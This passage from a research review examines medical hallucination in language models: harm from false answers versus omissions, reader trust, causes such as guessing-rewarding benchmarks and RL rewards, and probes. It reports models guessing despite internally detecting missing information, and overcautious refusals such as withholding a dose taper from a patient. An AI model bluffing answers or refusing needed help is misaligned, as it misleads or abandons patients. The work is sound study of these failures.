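| Hallucinated answers, out of all questions | 8% | 2% |
| False statements: mild, moderate, severe | 6, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Weighted harm from false statements | 38 | 9 |
| Abstentions: mild, moderate, severe | None | 30, 8, 2 |
| Weighted harm from abstentions | 0 | 142 |
| Total | 38 | 151 |

Model B has a quarter of Model A's hallucination rate but about four times its weighted harm. The result doesn't depend on the steep weights, since weights of 1, 2 and 4 give totals of 12 for Model A and 57 for Model B.

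It does depend on what happens next. A patient who gets no answer may phone a doctor, and a patient who gets a false one may not believe it. If f is the share of abstentions after which patients fail to get the advice elsewhere, and g is the share of false statements that they act on, the expected harm is 38g for Model A and 9g + 142f for Model B. Model B is safer when

142f < 29g, or f < 0.2g (approximately).

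If patients act on every false statement, Model B is safer as long as fewer than about one in five abstentions leave someone without the advice. If they act on only half, the limit falls to about one in ten. A model that abstains more often could therefore suit a hospital ward, where a doctor can give the advice instead, but be a poor choice for someone who can't get an appointment.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) measured harm from wrong advice and harm from omissions on 60 scenarios, most of them written so that a cautious model might withhold advice the patient needs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers, including its own, using a protocol written by a physician. The scale runs from 0 to 3 for wrong advice and from 0 to 4 for omissions.

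| Model | Harm from wrong advice | Harm from omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Mistral and Llama did about equally badly on wrong advice, but Llama's omissions were far more harmful. GPT-5.2 gave the least harmful advice. Its omissions ranked second most harmful, but only because 18 of its 125 scored replies were empty and each got the maximum omission score. Without them, its omission score falls to 0.64, the lowest of the six models. In the main test, nearly all its empty replies came from hitting the length limit.

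IatroBench also weights each scenario by urgency, from 1 for questions where caution is correct to 4 for emergencies, so a trivial omission in an emergency counts four times as much as it would in a scenario weighted 1. NOHARM weights each action instead, so the same omission counts for little even when the case is urgent.

Omission scores depend heavily on the marking rules. In one scenario, a patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one every time when a psychiatrist asked. The refusals scored 2 for omission harm. Some doctors might still prefer them, because they warned that stopping suddenly is dangerous and suggested ways to get a short-term prescription, and because no guideline supports a ten-day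 schedule.

A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, used simpler rules and found no omission harm in 477 of the 551 answers (86.6%) to which Claude had given at least 1 point. Two physicians who applied the simpler rules agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras concludes that the rules are at fault, because they limit a refusal to 1 point if it directs the user to help they can get. Researchers who add omissions to a benchmark therefore have to decide how to score a referral, and that decision can change the result more than the choice of grader.

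### Do readers notice the errors?

Readers often fail to recognise wrong medical advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 lay participants answers from doctors and from an older language model. Four physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. When participants guessed whether a doctor or the model had written an answer, they were right about half the time. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and often said they would follow the low-accuracy advice.

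People did somewhat better in *But it sounded confident*, a survey by Denecke and Gabarron (2026). The 115 participants read 15 short chatbot conversations, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Depending on the conversation, between 42% and 77% of participants disagreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate. On average, 58% disagreed, 23% believed the advice and the rest were neutral. The hardest error to spot was in advice about a headache with disturbed vision, which 36% accepted as accurate. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The researchers decided which advice was accurate without a clinician's review, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

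Medical training only partly protects against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Each suggestion was a single category for an image, and no one has shown that fluent written answers have an equally large effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a similar result from a simulated test with 223 health professionals, whose diagnoses were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

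Doctors also ignore good advice from models. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians NOHARM cases with and without access to GPT-5.4. Access improved their treatment plans, but they often left out valuable recommendations the model had made, and they still scored lower than many AI systems alone. A benchmark of models can't measure these omissions by doctors, even though they look the same to the patient as omissions by the model.

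The same gap exists for the public. Gringras cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which language models working alone identified 94.9% of medical conditions. People who used the models got the right answer less than 35% of the time, according to ScienceAlert, and did no better than people without them. A model with a low error rate on a benchmark may therefore be of little benefit to its users.

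None of these studies followed patients who acted on a false answer. The surveys recorded what people said they would do, and the randomised studies used test cases. To connect a hallucination rate to injuries, researchers would need a sample of real conversations, a clinician's assessment of each answer, and a record of what the patient did next. They would also have to follow up patients who got no useful answer.

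## Why do models hallucinate on medical questions?

Models give false medical answers for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. If a model never learned a drug's dose, developers can give it a document that states the dose or train it to abstain. Neither remedy helps much if the model already has the relevant facts about a patient but combines them wrongly.

### Errors from accurate text

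Developers first train a model to predict the next words in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Some false answers repeat false claims from web pages. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining would lead to errors even if every statement in the text were true.

Their proof links writing to a simpler task, sorting true statements from plausible false ones. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of both, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it a high enough probability. Then

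writing errors ≥ 2 × sorting errors − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid responses to a question, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text. Correct grammar follows patterns, so sorting is easy and the formula allows a low error rate. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the training text doesn't mention it, sorting is little better than tossing a coin, and the minimum error rate can be close to 100%. V/E is tiny in this case, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and an abstention.

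Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a pharmacist lists the drugs on 1,000 prescriptions and 50 of them appear only once, about 5% of further prescriptions should name a drug not yet on the list. Similarly, a large share of facts that appear only once suggests that many others are missing from the training text.

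The 20% figure holds only for a very large collection. If a share s of N training facts appear once, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With s = 20%, E = 364 and δ = 0, the minimum is about 8% for a million facts and 18% for 100 million. An earlier proof by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or abstentions.

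These results apply to a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training text. Later training can change both the probabilities and the answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point.

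The rule about one-off facts also does not explain invented references. A published paper's title usually appears in many places, such as journal websites and other papers' reference lists, so by that rule models should rarely get it wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of their argument, and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

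### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many errors survive because most benchmarks reward guessing.

If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model with probability p of answering a question correctly has an expected score of p for answering and 0 for abstaining. Answering therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero, however unsure the model is.

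If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the benchmark has to set L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
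|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model can expect to gain by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. That threshold may be too low for a question about a child's dose of morphine and too high for one about the history of aspirin. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match every penalty to the real harm of a wrong answer. They propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust its threshold.

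"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and finds that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for expressing doubt, but may still score an abstention lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. None of the ten is a medical benchmark, though exams such as MedQA are usually scored the same way.

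For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects a simple fix for hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. They used 4,326 short general-knowledge questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The shares of wrong answers in the table follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Correct, without fix | Correct, with fix | Wrong, without fix | Wrong, with fix |
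|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The fix cut wrong answers by between one-third and about two-thirds, but every model also gave fewer correct answers. A developer who adopted it would therefore score lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

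This is good evidence that common scoring rules discourage caution, but it doesn't show that they caused the models' overconfidence. A direct test would be to train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare their errors. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and they attribute much of the responsibility to benchmark designers, although developers decide which scores to pursue.

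The models also guessed too much when the instructions discouraged it. In another part of the experiment, each question stated how much credit a model would earn for abstaining. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but at levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the fix, which is worse than if they had abstained every time. Either they overestimated their chances of being right, or an instruction could not easily override their training to answer.

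Some medical results don't fit this explanation. When GPT-5.2 had a whole drug label to read, almost half of the questions it declined to answer were probably answered in the label, which is the opposite of guessing. Two Gemini 4 versions had a hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience, which suggests that developers can make a model cautious even while most leaderboards still reward guesses.

### Rare facts and outdated advice

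The usual dose of a common drug appears in thousands of documents, but a rare side effect may appear in only one case report. Kim and colleagues argue that training data contains too few examples of rare diseases, and that models fill the gap with patterns from unrelated conditions. Patterns can help with part of an answer. For example, many drugs with names ending in "-pril" belong to the same class of blood pressure medicines, so a model could correctly guess what an unfamiliar one does. The name doesn't reveal the dose, but the model can still produce a plausible number.

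The best evidence about rare knowledge comes from outside medicine. Models guess about obscure paintings and papers but abstain on invented ones, and Fan and colleagues think this is because the obscure ones left faint traces in the training data. Such traces give a guess some chance of being right, so guessing would be worthwhile under the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

But the researchers didn't measure how often each item appeared in the training data. They chose papers with fewer than 50 citations, and citation counts are only a rough proxy for that frequency. Missing knowledge also doesn't determine whether a model answers or abstains. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

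Frequency may also explain why models cite real documents for claims those documents don't contain. Fan and colleagues suggest that titles are often repeated online, while a paper's details may appear only in its full text.

Models can also give outdated advice when they have plenty of text to learn from, because most of that text is wrong by today's standards. Suppose 900 pages in the training data give an old blood pressure target and 100 give the new one. A model whose probabilities match the text would give the old target about 90% of the time. A rule to answer only above 75% confidence wouldn't prevent this, since the model would be about 90% confident in the old target. Fetching the current guideline would help more, if the model follows it instead of its training. Kim and colleagues recommend regular retraining and retrieval for this reason.

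There is less direct evidence on how often outdated training data causes errors. Lu and colleagues tested for outdated knowledge on only a small set of samples, and a wrong answer on one of them doesn't show whether the model had learned the new advice and failed to use it, or whether the advice was missing from its training data.

### Training on facts the model does not know

After pretraining, developers typically fine-tune a model on example questions with good answers. If a doctor writes an answer with the correct dose of a new drug that the pretraining text never mentioned, the example teaches the model this dose, but it can also teach it to state a dose when nothing it has learned supports one. That habit may carry over to other drugs.

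According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on new information lowered hallucination rates at first and raised them later. This may be because the model first learns how to answer in the expected form and only later memorises the unfamiliar facts. Fan and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on human-labelled data made models less factual when the data contained knowledge new to them. Neither result comes from a medical benchmark.

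This evidence seems to conflict with the common advice to train models on more medical data. Kim and colleagues cite work in which training on biomedical text improved a model's understanding of clinical language, and they recommend regular fine-tuning as medical knowledge changes. The evidence and the advice could both be right, because many documents about a new drug give a model repeated support for the same facts, whereas a single question-and-answer pair mostly shows it how to respond. The amount of training also matters, since the harm Gekhman and colleagues found came later in training.

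The high hallucination rates of older medical models would fit this explanation, but their weaker base models would produce the same pattern. To separate the two causes, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model only on medical questions that the original answered correctly, and another copy on an equal number that it answered incorrectly. If the second copy then invented more facts about drugs that appeared in neither set, fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts would be the likely cause.

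Developers could also reduce the risk by testing the model before they write the training examples. If it repeatedly answers a question wrong, they could supply a document with that question or use "I don't know" as the target answer. Training on "I don't know" teaches the model caution but doesn't teach it the missing fact.

### Facts that are present but badly combined

Suppose a patient's notes record a rash on Sunday and a first dose of penicillin on Monday. A model that attributes the rash to the penicillin has the facts it needs but has ignored their order. Penicillin and rashes appear together in many medical texts, so the model is likely to produce a sentence linking them whatever the dates are. Kim and colleagues describe this as relying on statistical associations instead of reasoning about causes.

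This explanation fits their physician audit, which traced most hallucinations to faulty reasoning about cause or time. It may also fit the drop in BioMistral's accuracy as questions drew on more discharge summaries.

A model can fail even when the question contains all the information needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. The model processes the word as a few multi-letter fragments, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

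*Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 5,000 samples covering skills from recognising medical terms to managing complex cases. All of the models had difficulty predicting how long a patient would stay in hospital and other outcomes that depend on time. This is only weak evidence about hallucination, because a wrong forecast is not an invented fact, and length of stay can depend on details the notes may not mention, such as whether someone is available to care for the patient at home.

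Physicians in the audit can classify the error in a finished answer, but they can't see what produced it. If a model wrongly attributes a patient's cough to a drug, it may have reasoned badly or may never have learned the drug's side effects. Researchers could distinguish these causes by adding the side effects to the question and asking again. If the error disappeared, the model probably lacked the knowledge.

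### Reading errors from a model's neurons

Vankadaru and colleagues looked for signs of hallucination inside three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that computes a number, its activation, for each fragment of text. These models have 11,008 or 14,336 neurons in each layer.

The researchers ran about 21,000 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and two parts of PubMedQA through each model and labelled every answer correct or hallucinated. They recorded the activations just as the model began its answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of hallucination.

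AUROC measures the probe's success. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher probability of being hallucinated than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Probe | Probe, 500 random neurons | Knowing only the question set | Probe, MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
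| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Neurons selected for their link to hallucination outperformed randomly chosen ones only in groups of fewer than about 50. In groups of 300 or more, random neurons did equally well. The signal therefore seems to be spread across the layer rather than concentrated in a small set of "hallucination neurons".

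The last two columns suggest that the probe's scores are less impressive than they look. The question sets differ greatly in difficulty. Meditron got 74% of MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of those in the machine-generated part of PubMedQA. The study's error rates imply that a detector that recognised only which set a question came from would score 0.77 for Meditron. The probe scored only 0.80, and it scored 0.58 when Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested it on MedQA alone.

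The probe may therefore mostly detect the type of question for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA. The evidence that it detects errors is better for Llama 3.1, where it scored 0.79 on MedQA alone and still reached 0.76 there after training on MedMCQA. But to catch 90% of Llama's wrong answers, the probe would have to flag about 45% of all answers, and more than half of those would be correct.

The team next tried to reduce hallucination by changing the models' activations as they answered. They shifted the selected neurons in one layer and, separately, shifted the layer's activations along the average difference between hallucinated and correct answers. For comparison, they made similar changes to random neurons. Shifting the selected neurons changed the models' output only slightly more than shifting random ones (0.012 versus 0.008), and chance could explain the difference. Stronger changes didn't make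 the answers more accurate either.

Targeted changes were not significantly better than the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Several combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, so the test could have missed a real effect. Each change was also made to only one layer, and changing several at once might work.

A signal inside a model can reveal a problem without causing it. For example, if a probe detects that a question is unfamiliar to the model, changing the neurons the probe reads won't supply the missing fact. Other neurons also carry much of the same information, so they may cancel the effect of the change.

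The study labels every wrong answer as a hallucination, so the probe predicts mistakes on benchmark questions. These mistakes may have different causes from invented trials or references.

### How much of this is specific to medicine?

Models can make errors in any field when they predict from incomplete text, are scored in ways that reward guessing, or are fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts. Most of the evidence for these causes comes from general questions. In HalluHard, each model's failure rate on medical guidelines was within seven percentage points of its rate on research questions, with or without web search. This suggests that having to recall and cite detailed documents matters more than the medical subject.

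Outdated knowledge also affects law and software, but Kim and colleagues identify several features of medicine that could make errors more likely. Doctors' notes contain misspellings, missing entries and ambiguous abbreviations, such as "BP" for either blood pressure or biopsy. Medical terms and disease rates vary between regions, and training data may include few patients from minority groups. Kim and colleagues draw these explanations from earlier research and do not measure how many hallucinations each one causes.

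Errors about a patient's history are the most clearly specific to medicine. Historians and lawyers have to put events in order too, but medical records also contain test results, changing doses and symptoms that may have several causes.

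## Does training on mathematics and reasoning make medical hallucination worse?

Another explanation for medical hallucination is that developers' focus on training models in mathematics, code and step-by-step reasoning makes the models' medical answers worse. Good evidence shows that one common way of rewarding models for right answers makes them abstain less often. But most of that evidence comes from mathematics and general questions, and the few medical results are mixed.

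Training on mathematics and reasoning could make medical hallucination worse in three ways. Training on mathematics and code may crowd out training on medicine. Rewards for correct final answers may teach a model not to abstain. Long reasoning may add steps that the source text does not support. The corresponding remedies would be more medical data, a different reward, and shorter reasoning.

PlaceboBench does not show that training on mathematics and reasoning makes medical hallucination worse, although some of the strongest models in the test often went beyond the medicine documents. Blue Guardrails compared seven finished models, which differ in far more than their mathematical training. AI-Radar attributes Claude Opus 4.6's additions to an attempt at fuller answers, not to mathematics. In the studies below, the researchers who come closest to making this claim offer it as a hypothesis.

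### How developers reward checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses questions that a program can mark. The model attempts each question several times, writing out its reasoning and then a final answer in a set format. The program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring attempts more probable.

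One common method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

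Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. One is a lucky guess, three are wrong, and four say "I don't know". If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the lucky guess has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven has −0.38. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. It also strongly encourages everything in the lucky attempt, including any bad reasoning. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive to guess in benchmarks, but here it directly changes the model's parameters.

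Mathematics suits this method because a program can check a numerical answer against the correct one. Clinical answers are much harder to check. If a patient asks whether to stop a blood thinner before having a tooth removed, the advice depends on the drug, the reason for taking it and the patient's kidneys, and the best reply may be a question. Two good replies may also be worded completely differently. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) adds that clinical data are often noisy, incomplete or ambiguous. An LLM judge could assign the reward instead, but training would then also reinforce any wrong answers the judge accepted.

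Developers can avoid part of the problem by training on medical questions with one short answer. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) trained models on about 40,000 clinical cases of this kind, using a separate medical model to score each answer 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. This rule still gives the full reward to a correct diagnosis supported by an invented trial.

### Rewards that never pay for "I don't know"

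Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the most direct test of the reward in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open-weight models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Before and after training, they tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing number.

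All four models abstained much less after training. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, on which the model earned a reward only by saying "I don't know". The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

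| Model | Word problems: standard training | With 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: standard training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The change restored abstention in the three larger models and also led them to abstain on factual questions unrelated to mathematics. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Accuracy fell by at most three percentage points on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems and by up to ten points on a harder set of 40.

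This result counts against the idea that training on mathematics is itself harmful. Both kinds of training used mathematics problems, and they differed only in that one included unanswerable problems and rewarded the model for abstaining. A developer worried about abstention could therefore keep the mathematics training but change the reward.

The remedy may be less complete than the table suggests. All the factual questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues checked for needless abstention only on mathematics, and they list clinical decisions among the areas that still need testing. They also used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite training problems so that they were unanswerable, and about 13% of the rewrites had failed in a sample that two of the researchers reviewed. For some of these, training would have rewarded the model for declining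 a problem it could solve.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found the same pattern in larger models. They collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training had improved their accuracy.

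To find out which stage of training was responsible, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage. Abstention generally improved as the models learned from example answers and then from preferences between answers. It got worse in the last stage, which rewarded the models for solving mathematics problems and following precise instructions, tasks where success can be checked. The researchers hypothesize that such clear-cut rewards affect how a model handles uncertainty.

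On questions with missing context, by contrast, abstention dropped sharply when the models learned from example answers, before they were rewarded for mathematics. The researchers think the examples included too few questions of this type. They give the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Patients often leave out such details, so the earlier stage of training may matter more for medicine.

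AbstentionBench also includes a medical dataset, MediQ, on which the share of correct abstentions was close to zero. Nearly all the models in that comparison were ordinary ones without reasoning training, so such training does not explain their failure to abstain on medical questions. With abstention already so rare, reasoning training could hardly reduce it further.

Newer comparisons support the general finding. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested ordinary and reasoning versions of models from six families, and told the models that information might be missing. The ordinary versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the reasoning versions showed the opposite pattern. This may be partly because reasoning models are better at the answerable questions. But the reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning,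 then kept going and often answered anyway.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. If so, training should be able to make their answers reflect this. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this with a reward that favours correct abstention and penalises reasoning that continues after the model has determined whether anything is missing from the question. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. About 60% of their training questions were unanswerable, a far higher share than in the experiment by Shi and colleagues.

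Some research suggests that reasoning training doesn't have to increase hallucination. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models hallucinated less after training first on example answers and then with checkable rewards. Using only one of the two tended to increase hallucination. Many of the reasoning models in these tests learned only from examples of another model's reasoning, so their results may understate how well reasoning training can work.

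### Does mathematics crowd out medicine?

Evidence on crowding out comes mainly from *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, which compared two models of seven billion parameters. One was Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and the other was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model, mainly about mathematics and code. Both received the same medical training, first on about 40,000 worked examples and then, in a second version, with rewards for correct answers.

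The researchers tested the models on five medical question sets. They also had GPT-4o split each model's reasoning into steps and check the medical fact in each step against textbooks. The share of steps that passed is roughly the opposite of a hallucination rate.

| Starting model | Medical training | Average accuracy | Steps that agreed with textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Examples | 52.8% | 63.4% |
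| Qwen2.5-7B | Examples, then rewards | 60.0% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek's version | Examples | 38.1% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek's version | Examples, then rewards | 31.5% | 54.3% |

The model with the mathematical background did worse on both measures. After training on the examples, 43.5% of its steps failed the textbook check, compared with 36.6% for the general model. It trailed even on PubMedQA, the only one of the five datasets that supplies a source abstract, by 5 points after training on the examples and by 28 points after training with rewards.

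The researchers suggest that the medical training may have conflicted with what the model had learned from mathematics and code, but this is a guess because they did not vary the amount of mathematics. DeepSeek's version had also learned to write long chains of reasoning, while the medical examples stopped at 1,024 tokens, a mismatch that might have hurt it regardless of subject. Without scores for DeepSeek's version before medical training, the comparison also can't show whether mathematics had displaced medical knowledge or had only made the model harder to retrain.

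*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the opposite impression. It describes a larger, newer medical model based on Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. Its developers trained one version that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. On HealthBench Hard, a difficult set of health conversations, the reasoning version gained 27.7 points over Gemma and the other version gained 18.9. Reasoning raised the score by less than one point in Gemma and by almost ten in the medical model. On four multiple-choice tests, however, the reasoning version's scores barely changed. HealthBench scores are not hallucination rates, but these results suggest that reasoning and medical training can strengthen each other, at least at this size.

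If crowding out were the main problem, extra medical training should reliably reduce hallucination. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) provide the before-and-after comparison that most studies of medical models lack. They recombined parts of real terms into more than 60,000 plausible names that refer to nothing, like "levamisole dermatitis", and asked models questions such as what each name means and when it originated. Any answer other than an abstention counts as a hallucination.

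| General model | Hallucination rate | Medical version | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.1% | MedGemma 4B | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.8% | BioMistral 7B | 76.0% |

Medical training roughly halved the hallucination rate for Gemma but raised it for Mistral, so more medical text is evidently not enough to lower it reliably. How the training teaches a model to handle unfamiliar terms probably matters at least as much.

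*Knowledge or Reasoning?* also shows that rewards can help with facts. Before any medical training, 49.7% of the general model's reasoning steps agreed with textbooks. Training it with rewards for correct medical answers, without the worked examples, raised this to 60.2%. The researchers think that rewards add few new facts but steer the model away from reasoning that relies on wrong ones. In one case about a patient who had lost hearing after chemotherapy, the model trained only on examples blamed carboplatin and gave the wrong mechanism, while the model also trained with rewards correctly chose cisplatin. None of these tests measured abstention, so the same training could have improved the model's facts and still made it more willing to guess.

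### Does longer reasoning add unsupported steps?

A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to introduce a false statement, but also more chances to detect one. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the task.

Reasoning helps in much of the medical evidence. Kim and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step lowered hallucination in 86.4% of their comparisons. In HalluHard, reasoning helped some models, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help further. Liao and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts had mixed effects on questions about hospital discharge summaries. A DeepSeek model improved from 76.9% to 78.3%, a difference of about 13 questions out of 962.

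But Kim and colleagues' figure is evidence only about prompting a model to reason, not about training it to. A prompt makes the model write more before answering but leaves its parameters, and so its existing tendency to abstain, unchanged. Training changes the parameters, and with them the model's answers to questions unrelated to the training problems. A prompt to think step by step could therefore reduce a model's errors even if earlier reasoning training had made the same model less willing to abstain.

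*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) compared Qwen models with reasoning switched on and off on two sets of medical questions. Reasoning made them slightly more accurate and slightly less likely to abstain. This is the closest match to the claim on medical questions, but the same caution applies. Switching reasoning off doesn't undo the training, so the comparison can't show what the training did.

Reasoning can also lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) examines general trivia questions that Qwen3 models answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it, and calls these errors thinking-induced hallucinations. Any method that changes some answers will produce such cases, so they show harm overall only if they outnumber the wrong answers that reasoning corrects.

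*HalluWorld* (2026) measures the overall effect of reasoning by comparing answers with an artificial world whose facts are fully known. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% to 5.0% of cases at every level of reasoning, including none. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum, and on questions about causes it rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. This may be a warning for medicine, because physicians in Kim and colleagues' study traced most hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing. However, an artificial world is very different from a patient's record, and GPT-5.5 showed no such rise.

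Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models generally hallucinated more about invented terms than ordinary models did, but they did not compare the reasoning models with the models they were trained from. In their test, more reasoning did not increase hallucination. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated in 54.8% of answers at low reasoning effort and 41.0% at medium when asked what an invented term meant. At medium effort the model often ran out of space before finishing, and the rates exclude those attempts, so the true difference is uncertain.

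Warner and colleagues found that reasoning models typically wrote more on medical questions they got wrong, though reasoning models did better overall. Hard questions probably cause both the length and the errors. In an example from *From Small to Large* (2026), two Qwen models of different sizes wrote equally fluent explanations for the same exam question but disagreed on one anatomical fact that decided the answer. The study describes the typical error among its models as reasoning confidently from a wrong premise to a conclusion. Shortening the reasoning would not correct the premise, but a source that states the fact might.

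### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could separate the explanations by training four copies of one base model for the same number of steps and keeping a fifth copy without the extra training.

| Training questions | Reward for correct answers only | Reward for correct answers and justified abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Copy A | Copy B |
| Medicine | Copy C | Copy D |

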